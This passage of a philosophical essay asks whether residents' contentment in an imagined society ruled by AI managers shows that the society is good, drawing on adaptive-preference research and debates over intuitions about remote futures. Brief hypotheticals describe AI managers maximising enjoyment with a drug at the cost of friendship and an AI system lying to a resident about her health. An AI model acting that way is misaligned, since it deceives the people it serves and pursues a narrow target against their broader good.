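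Better information about the charge's effect on traffic can explain only a small part of the growing support for it. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, tested this explanation with six surveys from 2004 to 2011. In any one year, people were more favourable if they expected to pay little or believed that the charge reduced congestion. But these beliefs changed only slightly over the years, while support rose in every group. The people of Stockholm were not unusual to begin with, since attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge, resembled those in Stockholm before the trial.

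Eliasson suggests that people had no firm opinion about congestion charging itself and based their view on an issue they already knew. People disliked the charge if they thought of it as a tax or a road toll, and liked it if they thought of it as an environmental measure. Newspapers may have helped shift people towards the environmental view. The share of articles with a favourable angle rose from 3 percent before the trial to 42 percent during it. Politicians also stopped arguing about whether the charge should exist and began arguing about how to spend the money.

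In *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (Winslott Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues, 2009), almost half of the respondents said that their attitude had changed during the trial, mostly for the better. Eliasson, however, estimates that people did not notice more than half of the overall change in their attitudes. A resident of Arden who sincerely said that she had always favoured AI management might therefore be mistaken.

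Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. Support rose afterward, as it had in Stockholm, but about 57 percent voted against the charge in a referendum in September 2014. The vote was advisory, and the city kept the charge. Experience with a policy can evidently increase support for it without winning over a majority.

### In vitro fertilisation and compulsory sterilisation

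American opinion about in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also changed, though the polls are harder to compare. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority thought babies conceived this way were against God's will. Louise Brown, the first such baby, was born in England in July 1978. In a Gallup poll the following month, about 60 percent of Americans favoured the procedure, and more than half said they would use it if they were married and could not otherwise have a child. In 2013, only 12 percent told the Pew Research Center that using IVF was morally wrong.

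Hardly anyone had lived with IVF in August 1978, so people had not had time to get used to it. The birth of a healthy child gave them new information about an important worry, that the procedure might produce damaged babies. But the two polls asked different questions nine years apart, and opinion may have shifted well before Louise Brown was born. The later growth in acceptance is harder to interpret because by then many people had friends or relatives with children conceived through IVF. Those ties taught them more about the procedure, but would also have made most of them reluctant to condemn it.

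People can also grow to accept a serious wrong. In 1907, Indiana passed the first American law allowing the state to sterilise people against their will, supposedly to stop them from passing on defects such as "feeblemindedness". The Supreme Court upheld a similar Virginia law in 1927, and by the late 1930s about thirty states had such laws. In a 1937 poll for *Fortune* magazine, about two thirds of respondents supported compulsory sterilisation of "mental defectives". Doctors sterilised more than 60,000 Americans under these laws.

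The public had seen little of the policy in practice, because most of the operations were performed on patients in state institutions, so supporters would have been wrong to say that people had seen it working and come to accept it. Pollsters were also unlikely to ask those patients. In Stockholm, by contrast, the voters themselves paid. Approval after a change counts for more when it comes from the people who bear the burdens. If 90 percent of Arden's residents approved of the AI managers but the other 10 percent received all the bad housing, that approval would count little in Arden's favor.

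### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices have results that people cannot forecast at all. An experience is "epistemically transformative" if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, as when someone who has never seen colour sees red for the first time. It is "personally transformative" if it changes what the person cares about most. Paul thinks becoming a parent is often both.

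Under the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child cannot work out the expected value of having one by imagining parenthood, because she does not know what to imagine. It is also unclear whether she should use her current preferences or those she would have as a parent. Paul suggests she instead ask whether she wants to find out what her life and preferences would become.

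Critics reply that she can ask other people. Elizabeth Harman argues that a person can learn from testimony that an experience would be good for her, even if she cannot imagine it. Someone who has never had an anaesthetic can sensibly accept one on a doctor's word. A childless woman could find parents who were like her before they had children and ask how their lives have gone. Paul answers that people differ, so what is true of most parents may not be true of her, and that a person who leaves such a decision to statistics gives up an important part of running her own life. The first point is a reason to look for better statistics. The second has some force, but a decision based on good advice seems no less her own when it is about parenthood than when it is about surgery.

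A stronger objection to testimony comes from Paul's best-known example. Suppose a woman can become a vampire, and all her friends who have done so say they love it and would never go back. If becoming a vampire makes people love being vampires, they would say this whether or not they were better off. Harman herself raised a related problem in 2009. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may later be glad she did because she loves that particular child. Her gladness can be reasonable, but it does not show that having a baby at fourteen was the better choice. A resident of Arden might likewise be glad that the AI managers came because they introduced her to her husband.

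It is uncertain how far Paul's argument applies to Arden. Life there might be much like life in Brill, with the same sort of work, friends and weather, in which case people could predict it from what they know. The argument applies better to someone who grows up in Arden and never learns to think of public decisions as hers to make. It does not affect objections based on justice, since people can object to a dictator without knowing what it is like to live under one.

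### Better information or adjustment

Suppose that 30 percent of a country's people favour AI management before it begins and 80 percent favour it twenty years later. People may have discovered that it is good or adjusted to something they cannot change, and we cannot tell which from the figures alone.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if a person forms it by unconsciously scaling down her wants to fit what she can get. He does not count changes that come from learning or from deliberately training oneself to want less. Immune neglect and sour grapes seem to involve much the same mental process. Gilbert and colleagues describe how forecasters fail to foresee it, while Elster treats it as a reason to distrust people's satisfaction afterwards.

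Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert region of southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not complain about their condition until a government programme taught them that things could be different. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction cannot be the measure of justice, and she judges people's lives by her list of capabilities instead. She accepts that adjustment is often harmless, as when someone sensibly gives up a childhood wish to fly like a bird. But she needs her list to tell the harmless cases from the others, so a person who rejects the list may classify them differently. Critics of Arden face the same difficulty if they call its residents' contentment adaptive because the residents lack self-government. They have then assumed that self-government is part of a good life, which is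 the point in dispute.

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) is more cautious about blaming people's preferences. A woman who eats less so that her sons can eat more may be making the best bargain she can, since she will depend on them in old age, and may not believe that she deserves less. For Khader, a person's preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and she would probably change it under better ones. An outsider can sometimes check the last criterion, which makes it useful, but the first two still depend on some idea of what flourishing is.

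Researchers could look for several kinds of evidence:

- **Knowledge of alternatives.** If residents' approval falls sharply once they learn how people live elsewhere, ignorance was supporting it. Nussbaum's example fits this pattern.
- **Freedom to leave.** Approval means more if residents can afford to go, have somewhere to go, and stay anyway. Since people also stay for their families, researchers should look especially at those with few ties.
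- **Going back.** Elster suggests that learning tends to last, while mere habit reverses when circumstances do. If people who leave Arden soon prefer Brill, and those who return soon prefer Arden again, they are probably adjusting to wherever they live.
- **Reasons.** Someone who has learned something should be able to say what it was. It would help if she could name a fear that proved false, and if records from before the change showed that she had held it.

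Support for Stockholm's charge passes the first two tests fairly well. Drivers remembered the city without the charge, and voters could have abolished it. The seven weeks without the charge were a brief version of the third test, and most voters did not go back to opposing it. The support does badly on the fourth, since Eliasson found that beliefs about the charge's effects had hardly changed. That is not enough to call the support adaptive in Elster's sense, because people who could vote the charge away did not need to resign themselves to it. They may have come to think of it as a different kind of policy.

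Arden would be much harder to test, because its residents cannot vote the managers out and those born there would know human rule only from descriptions. The best evidence would probably come from people who had lived for several years as adults in each country, some starting in Arden and some in Brill, and who were free to settle in either.

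## Whether intuitions are a guide in futures unlike the present

Nobody has lived in a country like Arden, so nobody has learned from experience whether their judgment of one was right, as people often do with jobs, landlords and friends. Some philosophers and psychologists conclude that intuitions deserve trust only in conditions like the ones that formed them.

### The argument from distance

In steps, the argument is:

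1. Evolution, culture and personal experience formed people's intuitions about what is good and right.
2. Where those intuitions are accurate, it is because these processes corrected them under particular conditions, such as scarcity, illness and government by human beings.
3. A radically different future lacks many of those conditions.
4. Correction under one set of conditions is no reason to expect accuracy under very different ones, unless something links the two.
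5. Nobody has shown such a link for societies like Arden.
6. So there is no reason to expect intuitions about such societies to be accurate.

If the argument succeeds, a reader who recoils from Arden has no more reason to reject the society than she had before she reacted. Her reaction could still be correct, since even an unreliable method, such as a coin toss, sometimes gives the right answer.

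A stronger objection to the second premise could be raised, but it would apply as much to judgments about the family next door as to judgments about remote societies. Evolution favoured intuitions that helped people have surviving children, and cultures favour intuitions that hold groups together, neither of which is the same as accuracy. The argument from distance depends on intuitions being fairly good about familiar cases, and most of the dispute is about the fourth and fifth premises. Whether anything links Brill to Arden depends on what goes wrong with judgments about remote cases, which writers on the subject disagree about.

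### What goes wrong

The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles such as "do not steal", which they learned as children and can apply in a hurry. At the critical level, they ask which principles people ought to have. According to Utilitarianism.net's *Richard Hare*, he wanted a way to settle moral disputes that did more than report people's intuitions, since intuitions differ. The *London Review of Books* review of *Moral Thinking* says he complained of "intuitionists" who never leave the first level and treat their moral feelings as the basis of moral thought. In *Essays on bioethics*, Hare (1999) traces these feelings to upbringing and says that the question is "what they ought to be". He thought highly unusual cases were one reason to move to the critical level, because parents do not choose principles with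 such cases in mind. "Never accept a ruler you cannot remove" would have been a good principle to teach children in every country so far, but for Hare that would not show that it is good advice about Arden.

Joshua Greene, who also proposed reversing the experience machine, has a similar view but bases it on psychology. In a talk published by Edge, he compares the mind to a camera. The automatic settings are quick and usually work, while manual mode is slow but can handle situations the manufacturer did not anticipate. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) sets out the argument Greene builds on this comparison. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, whether through genes (a fear of snakes), culture (a fear of guns) or a person's own life (a fear of hot stoves). Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have too little experience of these kinds to handle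 it automatically, and he suspects that climate change and global terrorism are examples. He thinks people should rely more on conscious reasoning for such problems.

Greene goes further and argues that people facing unfamiliar problems should lean towards judging by overall consequences. He bases this on brain scans that associated such judgments with reasoning, and judgments about rules and rights with emotion. But Dale reviews evidence that the brain regions involved handle both reasoning and emotion, and finds that only one of the six regions in Greene's emotional network deals solely with emotion. A reader can therefore follow Greene's advice to think slowly about Arden without assuming that slow thinking favours the happier society.

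Robert Cummins raised a different doubt in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium* (1998), where he compared intuition to a scientific instrument. Galileo could point his telescope at a distant building, then walk over and check the image. Philosophers cannot check an intuition about justice this way unless they have another way to find out what is just, and if they had one, Cummins argued, they would not need the intuition. This doubt applies equally to familiar cases, since an intuition about a neighbour's broken promise is as uncalibrated as one about Arden. But the telescope also illustrates the link that the fourth premise mentions. Some of Galileo's contemporaries accepted that it worked on earth but denied that it worked on the sky. They were mistaken because light from the moon behaves like light from a church tower. Anyone who carries intuitions from Brill to Arden needs a similar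 reason to think that value works the same way in both.

Jonathan Weinberg set a lower standard in *How to Challenge Intuitions Empirically Without Risking Skepticism* (2007). Every source of evidence produces errors, and he asked only that its users be able to detect and correct them. Eyesight meets this standard because people know that it fails in dim light and can walk closer or touch the object. Weinberg thought philosophers had few such checks on their intuitions, particularly because they were willing to use intuitions about any case, however strange. Reversing the starting point of a choice is the kind of check he wanted, although it detects only one kind of error.

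Edouard Machery attributes unreliable judgments about philosophers' cases more to the cases than to the people judging them. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he argues that these cases tend to describe unusual situations, separate things that normally go together, and mix relevant details with distracting ones. He cites experiments in which judgments about such cases differ between cultures or change with how the case is presented, and he recommends suspending judgment about most of them. Arden separates good government from government that people can remove, so it has at least two of these features. On Machery's account, a society's remoteness from the present causes no special difficulty without these features, while a peculiar story set in a present-day village might be very hard to judge.

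If Hare or Greene is right, a reader can make progress by reasoning more carefully about Arden, but if Machery is right, she would do better to think instead about plainer cases, such as a hospital whose patients cannot appeal.

### Outlandish cases

Dancy (1985), in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, examines the step from judging an imaginary case to judging a real one. He asks whether the imaginary case establishes what someone ought to do or only a "prima facie duty", a consideration that favours an act but that others can outweigh. He also asks whether a verdict on one case must carry over to a second case that shares every feature that explained the verdict, even if the cases differ in other ways. Dancy thinks it hopeless to extract a principle from the imaginary case and apply it to the real one.

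Both questions matter for Arden. A reader who objects that nobody there can overrule the AI systems may have identified a flaw in the society without knowing how serious it is. If she then objects to a real hospital because its staff cannot override the scheduling software, she is assuming that nothing about hospitals changes the verdict. But Dancy's second question is also a problem for anyone who reasons from real societies to Arden. A lack of accountability may be bad in every society people have known because of other features of those societies, such as rulers who wanted palaces.

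Kathleen Wilkes argued in *Real People* (1988) that philosophers' thought experiments leave out details without which nobody can tell what would follow. A physicist who imagines a frictionless surface knows which other laws still hold, but a philosopher who imagines people splitting in two like amoebae seldom mentions how often it happens, whether they can predict it, or what becomes of marriage and property. The description of Arden likewise omits what the schools teach, who decided that the AI systems should take over, and what happens to residents who protest. Two readers who disagree about Arden may have filled these gaps differently, in which case neither has misjudged anything. More detail would help, though Karnofsky's experience with utopias suggests that it would also give readers more to dislike.

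Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) separates two objections to outlandish cases. The first is that moral principles exist to guide action in the actual world, so cases from other worlds are irrelevant to them. The second is that people cannot judge such cases well. The first objection may apply to cases about people who split, whom nobody expects to meet, but it is weak against cases about AI-managed societies, because governments could gradually hand decisions over to AI systems, and citizens would then need principles for judging the result. That leaves the second objection, which restates the argument from distance.

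### Benjamin Franklin's discomfort

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asks readers of *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) to imagine bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Yudkowsky thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. In the same way, he argues, a good future would unsettle people alive now because it was better, not because it had some hidden flaw.

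If Yudkowsky is right that nearly every very different future, including the good ones, would shock a visitor, then a reader's shock is weak evidence of whether a future is good or bad. He also warns against assuming that an idea is right because it is shocking, since most possible changes would make things worse and only a few of those that cause discomfort are improvements.

Franklin might be right about some of what shocked him, though. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If Franklin visited a factory farm and felt sick, his unfamiliarity might help him see what people who grew up with such farms overlook. But he might also feel sick at the sight of a heart transplant. He couldn't tell from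 disgust alone which reaction to trust, but he could ask what the patient and the farmed hens experience. He would learn that the patient was unconscious during the operation and grateful for it afterward, while the hens were conscious and suffering.

Intuitions about the experience machine may change in a similar way. Buscicchi suggests that most people may stop preferring reality as virtual reality becomes less fantastic. According to the argument from distance, those people would be better judges of the machine than Nozick's first readers were. But they might simply have got used to spending their time in virtual worlds.

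### How goods that go together can separate

People today who are healthy, well educated and fairly rich tend to enjoy their lives, get more of what they want, and have time for knowledge and friendship. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories therefore give fairly similar advice about how to help people. But they think this agreement depends on present conditions. A very advanced civilisation could create beings who feel constant bliss and know nothing, or beings who have everything they want and feel very little.

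Even when two goods are closely correlated, a society that is extreme in one is expected to be less extreme in the other. Suppose that enjoyment and friendship have a correlation of 0.9 across many societies, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, so about one society in six scores above 1 on each. If the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that the societies form an oval cloud on a graph, densest in the middle, a society that scores *x* on enjoyment has an expected friendship score of 0.9*x*. Actual scores spread around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44.

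| Enjoyment score | Expected friendship score | Expected shortfall | Chance that friendship is at least as high as enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 13% |

Someone who had experienced only the first two rows could estimate friendship from enjoyment and rarely be far off. In the last row, such estimates are off by half a standard deviation on average. This error is hardly alarming, because a friendship score of 4.5 is still far higher than in almost any society today.

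The deeper problem is that these figures describe societies that already exist, not what happens when somebody sets out to raise enjoyment. Suppose the correlation arises because a society's enjoyment score equals 0.9 times its friendship score plus a contribution from everything else, which usually varies much less than friendship. A society that happens to have an enjoyment score of 5 then probably has excellent friendships. Now suppose AI managers told to maximise enjoyment discover a harmless drug that contributes 5 by itself. They can reach the same score with friendship at today's average. With a stronger drug that contributes 6.8, they can reach it with friendship two standard deviations below the average, since 6.8 − 1.8 = 5. If people take the drug in the evenings, when they would have seen their friends, the societies with the most enjoyment will have the least friendship, and the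 correlation will become negative.

Familiar lives also do not show how separate goods combine. Suppose lives are scored out of 10 for happiness and for autonomy, and one theorist adds the two scores while another multiplies them. Both rank a life with 7 for each above a life with 5 for each. They disagree about whether a life with 9 for happiness and 2 for autonomy is better than one with 5 for each. It is better by addition (11 to 10) but worse by multiplication (18 to 25). People who have mostly seen the two goods rise and fall together could hold either view without noticing. The views give different verdicts on cases like Arden, which are also the cases people's experience has least prepared them to judge.

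Moorhouse and MacAskill favour a rough model in which a future's overall value is the product of several factors. In their example, five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034, and the best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. A civilisation that did very well on four factors and badly on the fifth would lose most of the value it could have had, and its citizens might not notice.

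The low average depends on the factors being independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average product would be about 0.17, more than five times as high. Independence is a reasonable assumption if technology lets people produce each good separately. But competent managers who aimed at all five could also make them rise together, provided they knew what the five were. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future, and that biases are more likely to affect judgments that neither experience nor theory constrains. This applies to their own model too, because choosing whether to add or multiply the factors also requires a judgment.

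### Theories and abstract principles

Even if intuitions about remote cases are unreliable, critics argue, we can't avoid intuitions by using a theory instead, because theories rest on them too. Most people who accept hedonism do so partly because it seems obvious that pain is bad for the person who feels it. Someone who rejects all intuitions therefore loses some of her reasons for believing the theory.

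According to the *London Review of Books*, Hare held that the logic of moral concepts entirely determines the rules of critical thinking, which would then need no help from intuition. Few philosophers accept that logic alone can determine these rules. Greene's manual mode has a similar difficulty, because reasoning needs premises. A person can reason perfectly from "only happiness matters" or from "nobody should be at another's mercy" and reach opposite conclusions about Arden.

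A defender of the argument from distance has a better answer, which is that she never claimed all intuitions are unreliable. She can still support a theory with intuitions about ordinary cases, such as the badness of toothache, and the theory then gives a verdict on Arden that does not depend on intuitions about Arden. This answer is partly successful, but several theories fit the ordinary cases about equally well. The adding theorist and the multiplying theorist, for example, agree about every familiar life but disagree about Arden. So the critics are right that the doubt extends to theories applied to remote cases, though they have not shown that intuitions about those cases are reliable.

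Abstract principles might still be more reliable in distant futures than reactions to particular cases. Engineers planning a flight to Jupiter use laws of motion that physicists first tested on falling weights and planets, rather than a feel for throwing balls. Similarly, the principle "suffering is bad for whoever suffers" contains nothing specific to the present century. If the badness of suffering depends only on how it feels, we have no reason to think suffering would stop being bad in Arden. This would provide the kind of link that, according to the argument from distance, is missing.

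But an abstract principle can still have a limited range. Newton's laws are very general, yet they are inaccurate for objects moving close to the speed of light. "More happiness is always better" might be a good approximation that fails when happiness increases without the things that used to accompany it. People can also be inconsistent about which level they trust. In the experiments by Nichols and Knobe mentioned at the start, participants judged responsibility differently in the abstract than in a concrete case.

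### Familiar relations in unfamiliar surroundings

A case involving new technology can still have familiar features. People can usually tell where a dot moving across a screen will go next, although their ancestors evolved without screens, because the dot moves much as a thrown stone does. Similarly, a resident of Arden whose AI system lies to her about her health is in roughly the same position as a patient with a dishonest doctor, a situation readers know a good deal about.

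Dale uses a similar point against Greene. Someone learning to drive can already judge distances and read signs, and has probably been a passenger for years. Only the combination of these skills is new. But nearly every decision combines familiar elements in a new way, so Dale doubts that anyone can say how new a problem must be to count as unfamiliar. He adds that the answer would vary between people, since climate change might be familiar to a climate scientist's daughter and strange to her friend. Greene suggests that persistent disagreement is a sign of unfamiliarity, but Dale replies that people also disagree about familiar problems.

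His objections are serious for Greene, who wants to sort problems into two groups and recommend a different way of thinking for each. They weaken the argument from distance less, because that argument doesn't need a sharp line between familiar and strange cases. A reader's confidence can fall gradually as a case becomes stranger.

It is therefore more useful to consider Arden's features separately than to ask whether the whole society is familiar. Housing officers, doctors and matchmakers already make choices for other people, many of whom know what it is like to live with the results. People have also lived under rulers they could not remove, but nobody has lived under such rulers who governed well for generations. A reader's judgment about whether an assigned flat can feel like home can therefore draw on plenty of experience, unlike her judgment about permanent and faultless rule, which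 is what Sparrow and his critics disagree about.

In line with this division, Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* summarizes Greene's later work as advising people to generally trust their intuitions in local, everyday matters and reason more critically about large institutions. The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic about intuition in general. Greene's *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) describes Railton's view that intuition can be sophisticated and flexible because it reflects a lifetime of hard-won experience. Even if Railton is right, the experience has to be relevant. A nurse with thirty years of experience may have excellent intuitions about whether patients would accept an AI doctor, but may know no better than anyone else whether a country should give up the power to dismiss it.

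### Favourable reactions

The argument from distance also applies to people who like the sound of Arden. They have no more experience of it than its critics have, and their imagination can mislead them as easily. Yudkowsky once invented a future for a story by adding every arguably good idea that offended him, including a rule against discussing science in public, so that people could discover it for themselves. He soon felt drawn to the place and began to wonder whether textbooks were a mistake, though all he had done was think about it a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a more general tendency to believe that one more attainable thing would make life almost perfect, and then to want something else after getting it.

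The case for Arden also depends on extending a judgment formed in the present to a remote case. A supporter might argue that if nobody's intuitions count, Arden's measurable advantages should decide, since its residents are by stipulation healthier and happier. But the belief that health and happiness make Arden better is itself such a judgment. It may well be safe to extend, for the same reason that suffering would probably still be bad there. Even so, it does not follow that health and happiness outweigh the loss of control. A supporter who says they do is, like the critic, weighing one good against another under conditions she has never experienced.

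Doubt about intuitions makes Arden's value more uncertain but barely changes the uncertainty about Brill's, because people know what life in Brill is like. If the choice is irreversible, this is a reason to wait, but not to think that Arden is worse.

### What an intuition would be wrong about

Metaethics studies what moral and evaluative judgments are about and whether anything makes them true. The meaning of the argument from distance depends on how we answer these questions.

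According to realists, facts about value do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If so, an intuition about Arden is accurate or inaccurate, much like a guess about the temperature on Mars, and everyone alive could be wrong. Cummins's problem is serious for realists because they have no independent way of measuring value. A commenter on an essay in Forethought's newsletter about handing moral decisions to AI demanded to know the most recent moral truth anyone had discovered and the evidence for it. A realist could name the wrongness of slavery, but her evidence would consist mainly of arguments and of judgments that now seem firm.

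Other philosophers think that value depends in some way on what people want or approve of. On these views, a person's settled dislike of Arden helps determine what is good from her point of view, rather than being evidence of it that might be wrong. She can still be mistaken about the case, for instance if she dislikes Arden because she wrongly expects life there to be boring. But if she understands Arden fully and still dislikes it, she is not missing some further fact.

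These philosophers have to say whose attitudes count. If only the attitudes of people today count, the contentment of Arden's residents cannot make Arden good. If only the residents' attitudes count, the reactions of present-day readers are irrelevant to whether it is good. A relativist can say that Arden is good by one standard and bad by the other, but that does not settle whether a government should build such a society. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people in the future could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so that they were delighted with mediocre lives. Anyone who counts only the residents' attitudes would have to approve of this.

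Most attitude-based views appeal to what people would want after informed reflection, so the kind of reflection matters. Franklin owned slaves for much of his life and became president of an abolition society in his eighties. Few people would choose the younger man's attitudes as the standard, but they have the benefit of hindsight. It is harder to choose between a reader's current attitudes and the ones she would have after a year of studying philosophy. Her view of Arden might even depend on whether she read Sparrow or Luck first. Reflection may also affect people less than philosophers hope. Sytsma and colleagues describe a study by Eric Schwitzgebel of 32 academic libraries, which found that obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Later work, however, suggests that students eat less meat after studying the ethics of eating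 it. Both findings are about conduct and do not show whose judgments are correct, but they are a reason to check how a given kind of study affects people before making it the standard.

Distance from the present also causes a problem that realists do not have. A reader may have no settled attitude to permanent and faultless rule by AI, because she has never had to form one. If so, in reflecting she would be making up her mind for the first time rather than uncovering what she already wants, and more than one answer might be open to her. Hare, who thought that moral judgments prescribe conduct rather than describe facts, could accept this fairly easily, because his critical level of moral thinking already involved choosing which intuitions to have.

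### Acting on the doubt

A reader who accepts some of the argument could become less confident. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that Arden is worse than Brill, but decides there is a 60 percent chance that her intuitions carry no information about such a remote case. If she would be 50 percent sure without those intuitions, her confidence should fall to 66 percent (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50), so she would still think Arden is probably worse. The 50 percent is a further assumption, and she might choose a higher figure because of Yudkowsky's remark that most possible changes are for the worse. But he was talking about changes in general, and the description of Arden rules out most of the ways in which a change can go wrong.

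If she has to vote, she still needs a way to decide despite her lower confidence. She could turn to a theory, but she would have to choose one, and the theories disagree most about the societies she needs them for. She could instead give each theory some weight and look for an arrangement that isn't terrible according to any of them. A version of Arden with close friendships, free choice of work and a human court of appeal would do fairly well on most lists. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that often no safe option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Such a compromise avoids the worst results but may still fall far short of the best.

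Another response is to defer to people who know the society from inside. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) advises writers of utopias to imagine a typical day for someone who has been adapting to the place for a while, rather than the moment of hearing the good news. A poor peasant may be thrilled to hear that he will never have to work again, then find two months later that this is not much fun. The advice helps writers avoid relying on first impressions, but an imagined resident knows only what her author knows. Real residents could report whether they were bored or afraid, and outsiders should generally believe them, while allowing that people can adapt to bad conditions. But residents' intuitions about whether self-government is worth three years of life would face the same problem as readers' intuitions, since Brill would be as unfamiliar to someone born in Arden as Arden is to readers.

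One attraction of keeping options open is that nobody has to judge Arden yet. Moorhouse and MacAskill list, among possible catastrophes, a first powerful generation locking in values it has not thought about. An irreversible move to Arden could be an example, and so could a permanent ban on anything like it. They also warn that a society could become so anxious to avoid moral mistakes that it grew overbearing and stifled the freedom it needed to improve. Options are also worth little to people who can no longer assess them. If a country kept a legal right to end AI management but taught nobody how to run a hospital or what elections had been like, its people would not really be able to use that right.

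A country could also approach Arden gradually. On his blog, *Cold Takes*, Karnofsky orders possible utopias from conservative ones, which change a few things about the present, to radical ones, which sound more perfect and more frightening. A town might let AI systems allocate its housing for ten years, keep the power to stop them, and publish what happened. Its people would then judge the next step with experience that nobody has now and that they could not get by imagining the steps. They would still not know what it is like to live without the power to stop the systems. Their values might also shift along the way, so it would help to write down beforehand what results would count as failure.
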